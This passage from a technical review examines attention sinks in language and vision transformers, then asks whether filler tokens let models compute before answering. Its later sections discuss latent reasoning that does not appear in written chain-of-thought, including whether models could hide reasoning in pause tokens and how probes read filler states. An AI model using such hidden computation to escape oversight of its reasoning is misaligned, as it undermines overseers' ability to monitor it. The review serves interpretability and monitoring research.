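*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) makes the most developed case that sinks can carry information. It describes the process as catch, tag and release, terms borrowed from marine biology, where researchers tag fish to recognise them later. A sink in the middle of a text first catches the attention of the tokens that follow it. The head then tags those tokens by adding the sink's value vector to each of them, which gives them a common component. The tokens carry this tag onwards in the residual stream, where later layers can use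 it to tell them apart from untagged tokens.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small task. The input is a row of numbers with a separator among them, and the model must output the average of the numbers after the separator. They worked out weights that let a two-layer attention model solve the task. Each token is a pair, with the number in the first place and the tag in the second. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. The table shows the sequence 1, 2, separator, 3, 5 with $s = 100$.

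| Token | Start | After the first layer | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 99) | ½ |
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 99) | ½ |

In the first layer, one token's attention score for another is the dot product of their pairs. Two numbers $x$ and $y$ score $xy + 1$, which is at most 26 here, while any number's score for the separator is 100. The numbers after the separator therefore place practically all their attention on it. The causal mask prevents the numbers before the separator from attending to it.

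The value matrix sets the first entry of each pair to zero and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator's value vector is (0, 100). Adding this vector to 3 and 5 gives them a tag of 99. The earlier numbers receive only (0, 1) from one another, which brings their tag to 0. The separator attends to itself, which also brings its tag to 0. In the second layer, the last token's score for each token is the product of the two tokens' tags, which is 9,801 for 3 and 5 and 0 for everything else. The model therefore averages 3 and 5 and outputs 4.

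The separator's value vector is (0, 100) in every sequence, so it contains no information about the numbers. The information is in which tokens receive it. A sink with a constant value can still help carry information about the input if its position varies or if tokens differ in how much they attend to it. Only the second is possible for BOS, because its position is fixed and every later token can attend to it.

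Zhang and colleagues wrote that tasks like averaging require this mechanism, but their theorem proves only that a particular set of weights using it gives the right answer. The published version, *Attention Sinks*, makes the weaker claim that the mechanism can solve the problem and emerges when a model is trained on it.

### Tags in trained models

Zhang and colleagues looked for tags in a real language model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks in the same prompt. When they reduced the head's outputs to their main directions of variation, the tokens fell into two groups according to which sink they attended to. The head had evidently marked the tokens, and something like the mark remained in layer 17, where a similar grouping was still visible. But tokens that attend to the same sink are often neighbours in the text and may resemble one another for other reasons.

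They then tested whether the model needs tags. They used three methods to prune Phi-3 Medium, deleting half its weights to make it smaller. One method, OATS, stores each weight matrix as a sparse matrix plus a low-rank matrix, which acts along only a few directions. In one head, setting the low-rank parts of the query, key and value matrices to zero removed the sinks. The other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, don't preserve low-rank structure and removed a sink that remained under OATS.

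All three pruned models had similar scores on the MMLU exam when the prompt contained no worked examples. As Zhang and colleagues added up to five examples, the OATS model came to score higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. They argue that tags help a model keep the examples separate, so losing the sinks makes the examples less useful. The result fits this theory but is weak evidence for it, because the three methods change weights throughout the model, and low-rank structure may matter for many reasons unrelated to sinks. A more direct test would remove only the tags.

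*Attention Sinks* reports that probes, small classifiers trained to read a property out of a model's hidden states, could tell from the tags whether a statement was true. It also reports that in reasoning models the mechanism involves more heads and accounts for more of the variation between tokens. It describes the first token as a sink that doesn't depend on the prompt and punctuation as a sink that does, which agrees with the derivation above. Zhang and colleagues had likewise suggested that the older theories, in which a sink serves as a bias or an off switch, are correct for the first token, and that tags explain the later ones.

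A tag could reveal whether a statement is true in two ways. The sink's value vector could differ between true and false statements, or it could stay the same while tokens attend to the sink more after one kind of statement than the other. The sink itself stores information about truth only in the first case. Even if a probe can predict from the tag whether a statement is true, the rest of the model may not use the tag for this. The same information may also be present in many other places.

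*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier to detect false statements in a model's output from the attention that sinks receive. The classifier's inputs come from attention weights alone, so in principle they could be informative even when the sink is a constant BOS token. But the classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, which pass something on to other tokens. An outside observer can therefore learn something from sinks about whether an answer is reliable, even if the model itself doesn't use that signal.

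### Can punctuation hold a summary?

A full stop is a natural place for a summary because it comes right after a complete statement and can attend to all of it. Later tokens could then attend to the full stop instead of every word. The causal mask allows this, but the way punctuation becomes a sink makes it difficult.

Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks that become sinks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which isolates them from the text they would need to summarise. A massive activation then makes any information they do hold hard to read, because rescaling shrinks all the other entries. In the earlier example, information in those entries would reach the keys and values about sixteen times more weakly than from an ordinary token.

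Wong and colleagues' secondary sinks form in the middle layers, so their tokens have had longer to collect information. But the feed-forward block then turns their vectors towards the direction of BOS, which leaves much of what distinguished them as a tiny part of a very large vector.

The information may survive, however. The small entries are still in the residual stream, and they matter again once a late block in Llama 2 7B cancels the massive activations. A punctuation token could therefore carry a summary through the middle layers even though other tokens can hardly read it there. A probe on the residual stream might easily find this summary and give the impression that the model was moving it between tokens.

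Punctuation is not always a sink. Llama 3.1 8B has a sink only at BOS in ordinary prose, so its full stops have ordinary keys and values and could pass on a summary like any other token. The same is true of a full stop in Llama 2 7B in the layers before its massive activation forms. To find out whether punctuation carries information, researchers need to check the length of its value vectors in the layer concerned, then change the values and see whether the model's answer changes.

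### What patches and registers hold

Vision transformers have no causal mask, so the derivation does not apply to them. Darcet and colleagues trained simple probes on individual patches from DINOv2. Probes on oversized patches identified the subject of a picture more accurately than probes on ordinary patches, but were less accurate at recovering the patch's own position and pixels.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* first shows that a sink can pass specific information to other tokens when a task requires it. A small two-layer transformer received random vectors and had to add a transformed copy of one of them, the source, to every position. In the trained model's first layer, the source became a sink. Every other token attended to it, and its value vector was as long as any other token's. Because the source differed from one input to the next, the sink passed on information about the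 input.

Large vision models behave somewhat differently. In two sizes of DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP, the [CLS] token is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in the deeper ones. Like BOS, some of these sinks pass on almost nothing. The others, mostly in the deeper layers, broadcast a shared update.

To see what that update contains, the researchers used activation patching, which copies hidden states or values from one run of a model into another to test their effects. They changed the value vector of a broadcasting sink and measured how far the image patches' final hidden states moved. Setting the vector to zero moved them substantially, so the broadcast matters. Replacing it with the value vector of a sink from a different picture had a much smaller effect than replacing it with that of an ordinary patch. Replacing it with the head's average sink value also had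 a fairly small effect.

Replacing the sink's value with one from a different picture did not cause the serious damage expected if the sink were passing information about the picture to the other patches. In the heads tested, most of what the sink broadcast was the same for every picture. An oversized patch can therefore contain a description of the picture, as Darcet and colleagues' probes indicate, while sending a largely constant update to the other patches. The experiment measured only the final states of the patches, so it would have missed any information that only the [CLS] token picks up.

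Registers show the same division. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, they take over most of the attention that would otherwise go to [CLS] and patch sinks. Most register sinks have short value vectors and pass on little, while a smaller group has values of ordinary length and broadcasts a shared update. If those broadcasts resemble the ones in the patching experiment, most of what registers send out is also independent of the image. Registers could therefore serve as working space, but much of the time many of them appear to be just a place for idle heads to attend.

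Vision-language models use a vision transformer to turn pictures into tokens, so information from the vision transformer can also reach the language model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) cites earlier work in which image sinks inherited from the vision transformer held coarse information about the whole scene. Such a token can contain information about parts of the picture that come later in the sequence, because it collected that information before the causal mask applied.

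### The claim that sinks encode global information

Yoo and colleagues studied language models that take in video, sound and text together, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni. They concluded that a sink's value vector serves as a "global signal", and Zhu and colleagues cite them for the claim that sinks can carry global information. Yoo and colleagues call the signal global because almost every token attends to the sink and so has the same vector added to it. They don't mean that the vector describes the whole input. A constant BOS can provide such a signal, and the derivation doesn't rule this out.

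Some of their experiments do challenge the idea that sinks are unimportant. They removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and measured its accuracy on AVHBench, which tests whether a model hallucinates sounds from visual evidence alone, or sights from audio alone. Removing a head that gave 76% of its attention to sinks raised the overall score by 1.4 points, while removing one that gave them 78% lowered it by 3.9 points, so attention to sinks was a poor guide to whether a head mattered.

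Yoo and colleagues infer that the sinks' value vectors carry functional information. A simpler explanation is that a head can attend to a sink most of the time and do important work on the few tokens where it doesn't. For example, removing the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B would lose its work on apostrophes even if its sink passed on nothing.

They also set the largest entry of each sink's key to zero. Attention to the sinks collapsed, and accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos, fell from 54% to 49% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 52% to 38% in SALMONN2+. The models therefore depend on the key. But a model that used a constant key to switch heads off would also lose accuracy, so the result can't show that the key contains information about the video.

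Finally, Yoo and colleagues let the sinks attend to later tokens, from the layer where sinks first appear to the second-to-last layer. If the sinks had lacked information, this should have changed them considerably, but their outputs stayed nearly identical. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.25 points on the benchmarks they tried. They conclude that the sink's direction was already stable before the change, as one would also expect of a constant with very large entries.

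### Giving BOS something to store

*BOS Summary* turns this last step into a method of its own and gets larger effects. As the model reads the prompt, Zhu and colleagues lift the causal mask for BOS at one layer, so that BOS can attend to every token in the prompt. The first position's output in each head changes from its own value vector to a weighted average of all of them:

$$o_1 = v_1 \quad\longrightarrow\quad o_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{1j}\, v_j$$

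The model adds this average to the hidden state of BOS, and the layers above compute new keys and values from it. All other tokens keep the usual mask, and the model then generates its answer normally. This requires no retraining.

This is consistent with the derivation because it removes the condition the derivation depends on. Zhu and colleagues start from the same argument and say that an ordinary BOS carries no information about the input. Their results are about what BOS can hold in a modified model and give no reason to think that an unmodified model stores anything there.

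In the modified models, BOS became strongly dependent on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested whether its hidden state could identify which of 500 inputs it came from, by comparing it with the average hidden state of each input's other tokens in the unmodified model. The best layer identified the correct input 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% for guessing. In Yoo and colleagues' work, by contrast, the sinks stayed nearly unchanged. Yoo and colleagues intervened only after the sinks had formed, so the choice of layer might explain the difference, although Zhu and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy across most layers.

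Accuracy also improved. The table gives each model's average score over four benchmarks when it answers directly, when the prompt asks it to think step by step, and when it runs with the same prompt and the changed mask.

| Model and input | Direct | Step by step | Step by step with BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 67.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 63.3 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
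| Gemma-3-4B, images | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 65.3 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 52.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 59.1 | 68.0 | 70.8 |

The gain for Llama looks large partly because step-by-step prompting had lowered its accuracy on two of the four benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, Llama scored 83.3% with direct answers, 78.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 84.0% with BOS Summary. On QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a passage, direct answers were still the most accurate. The gains on logic and mathematics questions are more convincing, at about 3 to 4 points over the better of direct and step-by-step prompting, although the logic scores varied by several points between runs.

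The models may have improved simply because they attended more to the prompt, not because they read the summary in BOS. Changing BOS made it a weaker sink in every model. Its share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, and almost all of that attention went to the question and instructions. In the Gemma vision models, most of it went to the image.

The size of this shift doesn't track the size of the gain. Llama's attention to BOS fell by only 2 points, yet it gained 3.6 points over the best competing method, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.4. So the summary may matter, at least in Llama. But having the prompt's contents in BOS evidently isn't enough to help by itself. SinkTrack, a competing method that also writes information from the prompt into BOS, left Qwen3-VL-8B with an average of 74.6, below the 77.3 the model reached with step-by-step prompting alone. The comparison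 between the two methods isn't quite even, because Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and benchmark, while SinkTrack wasn't tuned for each task.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the two explanations. Activation patching could help. If the models use the information in the summary, replacing it with the summary of an unrelated prompt should lower their accuracy. If they benefit only from a weaker sink, the replacement should make little difference as long as it attracts as much attention as the original.

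## Do filler tokens let a model compute more before it answers?

Filler tokens can let a model do more computation before it answers, and several recent models are more accurate with them, though some models don't benefit. The extra computation is parallel, so a model can work on more things at once but not through a longer series of steps. At least part of the improvement has another cause, because in one experiment fillers still helped when they could not attend to the question.

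### More width, no more depth

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of fillers by counting vectors. A model that has read $K$ tokens computes $K$ vectors in each layer before it predicts the next token. If $M$ fillers follow the question, it computes $K + M$. Each filler position can gather information from a different part of the question, and the answer can attend to all the filler positions.

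The longest chain of dependent steps stays the same. In each layer, a token's new hidden state depends only on states from the layer below:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, h_2^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's computation. Information can move up a layer or across to a later token, but not back down. In a model with $L$ layers, anything that reaches the answer has passed through at most $L$ layers, however many filler tokens there are.

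Written reasoning avoids this limit. The model produces each word from its top layer, then takes that word as input to its bottom layer, so the next word can build on a result that took all $L$ layers to compute. A row of dots can't pass a result back this way, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed.

Suppose a four-layer model reads a 20-token question. Without fillers, it computes 80 vectors. Adding ten dots raises the total to 120, but the longest chain of computation is still four layers. Ten words of written reasoning also raise the total to 120, but the model now runs 11 times, once for each word and once for the answer, so the longest chain can reach 44 layers.

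### What fillers can do in theory

Theorists describe these limits using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates include threshold gates, which turn on when more than a certain number of their inputs are on. TC0 contains problems that split into many small checks. Most theorists believe it excludes problems such as tracking a long series of shuffles or deciding whether two points in a network are connected, though nobody had proved this when the work below appeared.

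Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain why fillers can't take a transformer beyond TC0. Earlier work had shown that a TC0 circuit can simulate a transformer that answers immediately. Say the circuit needs at most $n^c$ gates for $n$ tokens. Adding $n^k$ fillers raises the limit to

$$(n + n^k)^c \le (2n^k)^c = 2^c\, n^{kc},$$

which is still a constant times a power of $n$. The number of layers in the circuit doesn't change, so the problem is still in TC0.

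Conversely, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that an idealised transformer with enough fillers can solve every problem in TC0. In the proof, each filler handles one combination of possibilities. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, the model could give each possible triple its own filler. A logical formula with $k$ variables needs about $n^k$ fillers for an input of length $n$. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses a more literal construction, in which each pause token represents a gate or a wire in a circuit, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer.

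It is harder to prove that a transformer needs the fillers. London and Kanade proved this for models that store every number with a fixed number of bits. Without pause tokens, such a model can do only as much work as a fixed power of the input's length, and some problems it could solve with pause tokens need more. They couldn't prove the same for models whose precision grows slowly with the input's length, because that would require showing that certain problems need large TC0 circuits, which is a long-standing open question.

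Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with enough fillers, the type of attention and the width of the hidden states don't affect which problems a transformer can solve, as long as it can tell its input positions apart. Precision and depth do matter. With fixed precision, the model can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class that has no threshold gates and excludes parity, the problem of deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones.

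Written reasoning lets a transformer solve more problems than filler tokens do because it adds depth. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer that can write reasoning of any length can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing out a record of the computation as it goes. Running the same layers repeatedly also adds depth, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a padded transformer can solve the network problem this way if the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In experiments, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written reasoning helped on problems thought to be inherently serial but not on problems in TC0.

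These theorems are a loose guide to real models, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. An arithmetic problem with seven operations may fit within the layers a large model already has, in which case fillers could help even though the problem looks serial. The theorems may also require a huge number of fillers. A formula with three variables and a 100-token input would take about a million, but most of the experiments below use at most a few hundred.

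### Early experiments

Researchers first tried filler tokens to find out why models answer better after reasoning step by step. The extra tokens might help by giving the model more computation, and the words might hardly matter. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter assistant with eight multiple-choice tests. They replaced the model's reasoning with strings of "..." tokens, from none up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for that question.

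The fillers did not raise accuracy on any test and slightly lowered it on some. But there was little to gain on most tests, since even real reasoning raised seven of the eight scores by less than five points or lowered them. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and fillers had no effect. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, reached a similar conclusion about other commercial models of the time.

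Goyal and colleagues suspected that models had never learned to use the extra positions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, inserting pause tokens at random until they made up 10% of each sequence. The model was not trained to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses after each question, and reported the better of the two results.

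The model beat a normally trained one on eight of the nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and 8 points on CommonsenseQA, but only 1 point (from 7.5% to 8.5%) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers added pauses only during fine-tuning, scores rose by smaller amounts on about five tasks and fell on GSM8K.

To check whether pretraining with pauses had simply produced a better model, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the pause-pretrained model without pauses. They found clear gains on only two tasks, so most of the improvement depended on having pauses before the answer. The pause token added only 1,024 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

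Pfau and colleagues instead chose 3SUM, a problem that suits parallel computation. The model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The items are strings of digits, added without carrying, so 7 + 5 gives 2. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items add up to 00. At one dot, the model can add 10 and 73 to get 83, then look in the next layer for 27, which completes the sum. It can check the other pairs at other dots at the same time. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

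A four-layer model with 34 million parameters could learn the task on lists of six items with or without dots. On lists of twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long.

To confirm that the model used the dots to compute, Pfau and colleagues froze all of the trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. On an easier version of 3SUM that the model could solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy. The retrained layer was therefore not solving the hard problem by itself.

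The model learned to use dots only when it was trained on the right examples. Half of its training examples included the written-out sum of every pair, which showed it how to divide the problem into parallel parts. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried examples with more human-like reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of the last. In eight of nine runs with these examples, the model didn't learn to use the dots, and in the ninth it hardly needed them.

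London and Kanade had similar trouble with parity. Their two-layer model never did better than chance when they trained it on the final answer alone, so they also trained it on intermediate results. With this training, the model without pause tokens had fallen to chance by 100 bits, while pause tokens let it handle much longer inputs. Part of the reason may be that the causal mask lets only the last bit's position and the pause tokens after it attend to the whole input. Removing the mask also helped, though less than adding pause tokens.

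This made it seem unlikely that ordinary training would teach a model to use fillers. London and Kanade argued that models would have little opportunity to hide reasoning in pause tokens, because written reasoning in training data is mostly sequential. But Pfau and colleagues warned that the failures of 2023 might not recur in larger models.

### Models that use fillers without special training

Larger models did benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt (December 2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems and on a set of generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 up to some number, placed after the problem. The table shows the accuracy of Anthropic's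 Claude Opus 4.5.

| Filler counts up to | Generated sums | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 30 | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| 300 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| 3,000 | – | 50.2% |

Most of the gain came from the first 30 numbers, and very long fillers were slightly worse than moderately long ones. The type of filler hardly mattered. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots and 51% with "lorem ipsum", a standard dummy text.

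A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the model might simply take the prompt as a sign that accuracy mattered. Greenblatt then tested a prompt that promised Opus 4.5 extra space but left out the filler, and accuracy was 45.8%, close to the baseline. With the filler but no explanation of it, accuracy was 50.4%, so the improvement came from the filler rather than the explanation.

Repeating the problem several times worked about as well as adding filler tokens for Opus 4.5, and better for some weaker models. On the generated sums, GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3% with ten copies of the problem, but only to 26.2% with fillers. Repeats have an advantage over fillers because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole problem.

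Several models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, gained nothing measurable from fillers on either set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46.1% to 53.3% on the competition problems but fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on the generated sums. The test itself may have caused the drop. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, and in a follow-up post Greenblatt reports marking any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. If fillers made Gemini reason more often, its score would have fallen even with no decline in its arithmetic.

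The follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), tests models on questions that require several facts in sequence. For example, to name the flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death, a model has to recall the age (37), then the state (Nebraska), then its flower. With filler that counted to 300, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones.

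The Gemini figures are less certain than the others, because there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface showing it. If the figures are right, they may still fit the theory even though each fact depends on the one before, because fillers could make each recall more reliable without making the chain longer. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions, which would make sense if they had run out of layers. Greenblatt also found that models did somewhat better when they could recall the facts in parallel and add them up, and that fillers helped substantially there too.

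### Thirteen models compared

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran the broadest comparison. They used 17 types of filler, including counting numbers, digits of pi, dots and animal names, and three tasks with 1,000 problems each: multiplying two four-digit numbers, working out sums like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a piece of code. All 13 models did the first two tasks, with ten solved examples and a filler that counted from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens).

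| Model | Sums, no filler | Sums, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
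| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Opus 4.5's gain on the sums, from 45.8% to 57.0%, closely matches Greenblatt's result. The standard error of each score is up to about 1.6 points even with all 1,000 problems, so changes of a point or two could be chance. GLM-5 and the two Qwen models showed no clear gain on either task. Four of the open-weight models improved at multiplication but not at the sums, where their baseline scores were much lower. Fillers may help only when a model can already solve a fair proportion of the problems.

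The largest gain in the table is Opus 4.6's 30 points on the sums, but the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 13. The asterisks explain the difference. Baherwani and colleagues began each model's reply with "Answer:" to stop it from reasoning in words, but the interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow this. These models sometimes reasoned in words anyway, particularly on hard problems, and the researchers discarded those replies. They discarded about 90% of Opus 4.6's replies with counting fillers, so its 91.7% score comes from the remaining problems, which were probably easier than average. The margins of error suggest that this score is based on fewer than 100 problems and the baseline on about 400.

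Opus 4.5's results suggest how much this can distort a score. When the researchers let it begin its own reply, it reasoned in about 60% of cases and scored 67.4% on the remaining sums. When they began the reply for it, it almost never reasoned and scored 57% to 58%. The abstract's 13 points probably refer to the best of these controlled runs, where it scored 58.3%, or 12.5 points above its baseline.

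Baherwani and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use fillers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the model better at multiplication, but afterwards the model was about as accurate without fillers (73.2%) as with them (73.6%). Training it to imitate Opus 4.5's filler-and-answer replies didn't help either. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about how Opus 4.5 had used it.

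### How much of the gain is computation?

If only the number of extra positions mattered, any filler should work equally well. This was nearly true in Opus 4.5, where most types of filler helped and none did harm. In Qwen3-235B, the effect depended on both the filler and the prompt. In one set of multiplication tests, all 17 types raised accuracy when the prompt contained ten solved examples, but 13 of them lowered it when the prompt contained none.

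Some fillers disrupt the model. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware, using animal names as filler cut its multiplication score from 90.6% to zero. The model had abandoned the short answer format and produced very long replies. A filler can therefore change a score by changing how the model behaves, and this might sometimes raise the score.

Changing the filler's position provides a better test, because the model processes filler placed before the question without seeing the question, and so can't use it to work on the answer. In Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, while putting the same words before it gave 73.4%. On the sums, accuracy was 45.8% without the words, 52.5% with them after the question and 44.2% with them before it. These results fit the idea that the model uses filler to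 work on the question. But only filler after the question puts more distance between the question and the answer, and that distance could also explain the results.

To separate these explanations, Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the prompt in Qwen3-235B. With no solved examples in the prompt, a counting filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. This made the filler's hidden states the same for every problem, like those of BOS, but accuracy was still 60.7%.

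In this test, almost none of the gain came from the model processing the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may work by shifting positions or redistributing attention. For example, the larger distance from the question could change which parts of it some heads attend to, or heads with nothing to contribute could use the filler as an attention sink.

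A second set of runs, with a baseline accuracy of about 42%, gave the same result. The filler raised accuracy to 47.2% normally and to 48.8% when it couldn't attend to anything earlier. Preventing the filler tokens from attending to one another lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and blocking only their attention to the question lowered it by 0.9. Those differences may not mean much, because accuracy with unblocked filler varied from 47.2% to 50.8% between runs.

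The finding may not apply to other models. In these tests, unblocked filler raised Qwen3-235B's scores by roughly 4 to 9 points, not far below the 10 points Opus 4.5 gained on multiplication, but similar gains can have different causes. Outside researchers can't block attention in Opus 4.5 because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Fillers could therefore be helping Opus 4.5 compute more before it answers, even though they didn't do so in this Qwen test.

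Qwen3-235B's fillers hold information about the problem in at least one other task, variable counting. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state across the filler. At layer 75 of 94, the probe was right 70% of the time with animal names, which help on this task, and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, which help much less. The probe for prompts without fillers was right 56% of the time, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model may not use that information, though, and the researchers ran their attention-blocking tests only on multiplication.

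They also used activation patching on the variable-counting task, copying hidden states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}}$$

Replacing the states at all filler positions recovered more than 90% of the difference at every tested layer from 0 to 30. Recovery fell to 54% at layer 50 and to slightly below zero from layer 70 on. Replacing the state at a single position had no effect.

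Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit begins in the early layers, but high recovery there is unsurprising because replacing every filler state at the bottom of the network is almost the same as replacing the filler tokens themselves. The decline in later layers is more informative. If replacing the filler states makes no difference from layer 70 on, later tokens must already have received whatever they use from the filler. This could be part of a calculation, which *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tries to decode from filler states, or a constant signal that depends only on the type of filler.

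## What happens inside filler positions, and can it be read?

In at least two large open-weight models, filler positions hold intermediate results of a calculation, and swapping those results for others can change the model's answer. People with access to a model's hidden states can often read these results with fairly simple tools, at least when each result is a single number or name. It is less clear that these stored results are why fillers raise accuracy.

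### First attempts on 3SUM

The earliest evidence comes from small models trained on 3SUM, the problem of finding three items in a list that add up to zero. Pfau and colleagues did not decode the filler dots, but the number their model needed is a clue to what the dots did. A list of fourteen items has 91 pairs, and the model had 184 dots. It reached 98% accuracy with 60% of them, or about 110, roughly what we would expect if each useful dot added up one pair.

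Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to read the dots of a similar model with the logit lens. A language model normally predicts the next token by rescaling its final hidden state and multiplying it by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens does the same to a hidden state $h$ from an earlier layer:

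$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. At the dots, the first two of the model's four layers gave mostly digits from the problem and its working. The dot became a common top prediction in layer 3 and the dominant one in layer 4, where the digits usually ranked second. Bharadwaj concluded that the model does the working in its early layers and then overwrites it with dots. When Bharadwaj made the model write its highest-ranked token other than a dot, it produced readable working, and its answers were no less accurate.

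This evidence is weaker than it looks, because half of the training examples had the working written out, so a model that can't write dots may switch to the other format it has learned. The lists also had only seven items. Pfau and colleagues' model could solve lists of six without dots, so Bharadwaj's model may not have needed them.

### Four tasks with known steps

*Reading Between the Dots* is the most detailed study of large models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks examined DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). They chose questions that require at least one intermediate value, so that they would know what to look for. The table shows accuracy without fillers and with the best filler.

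| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
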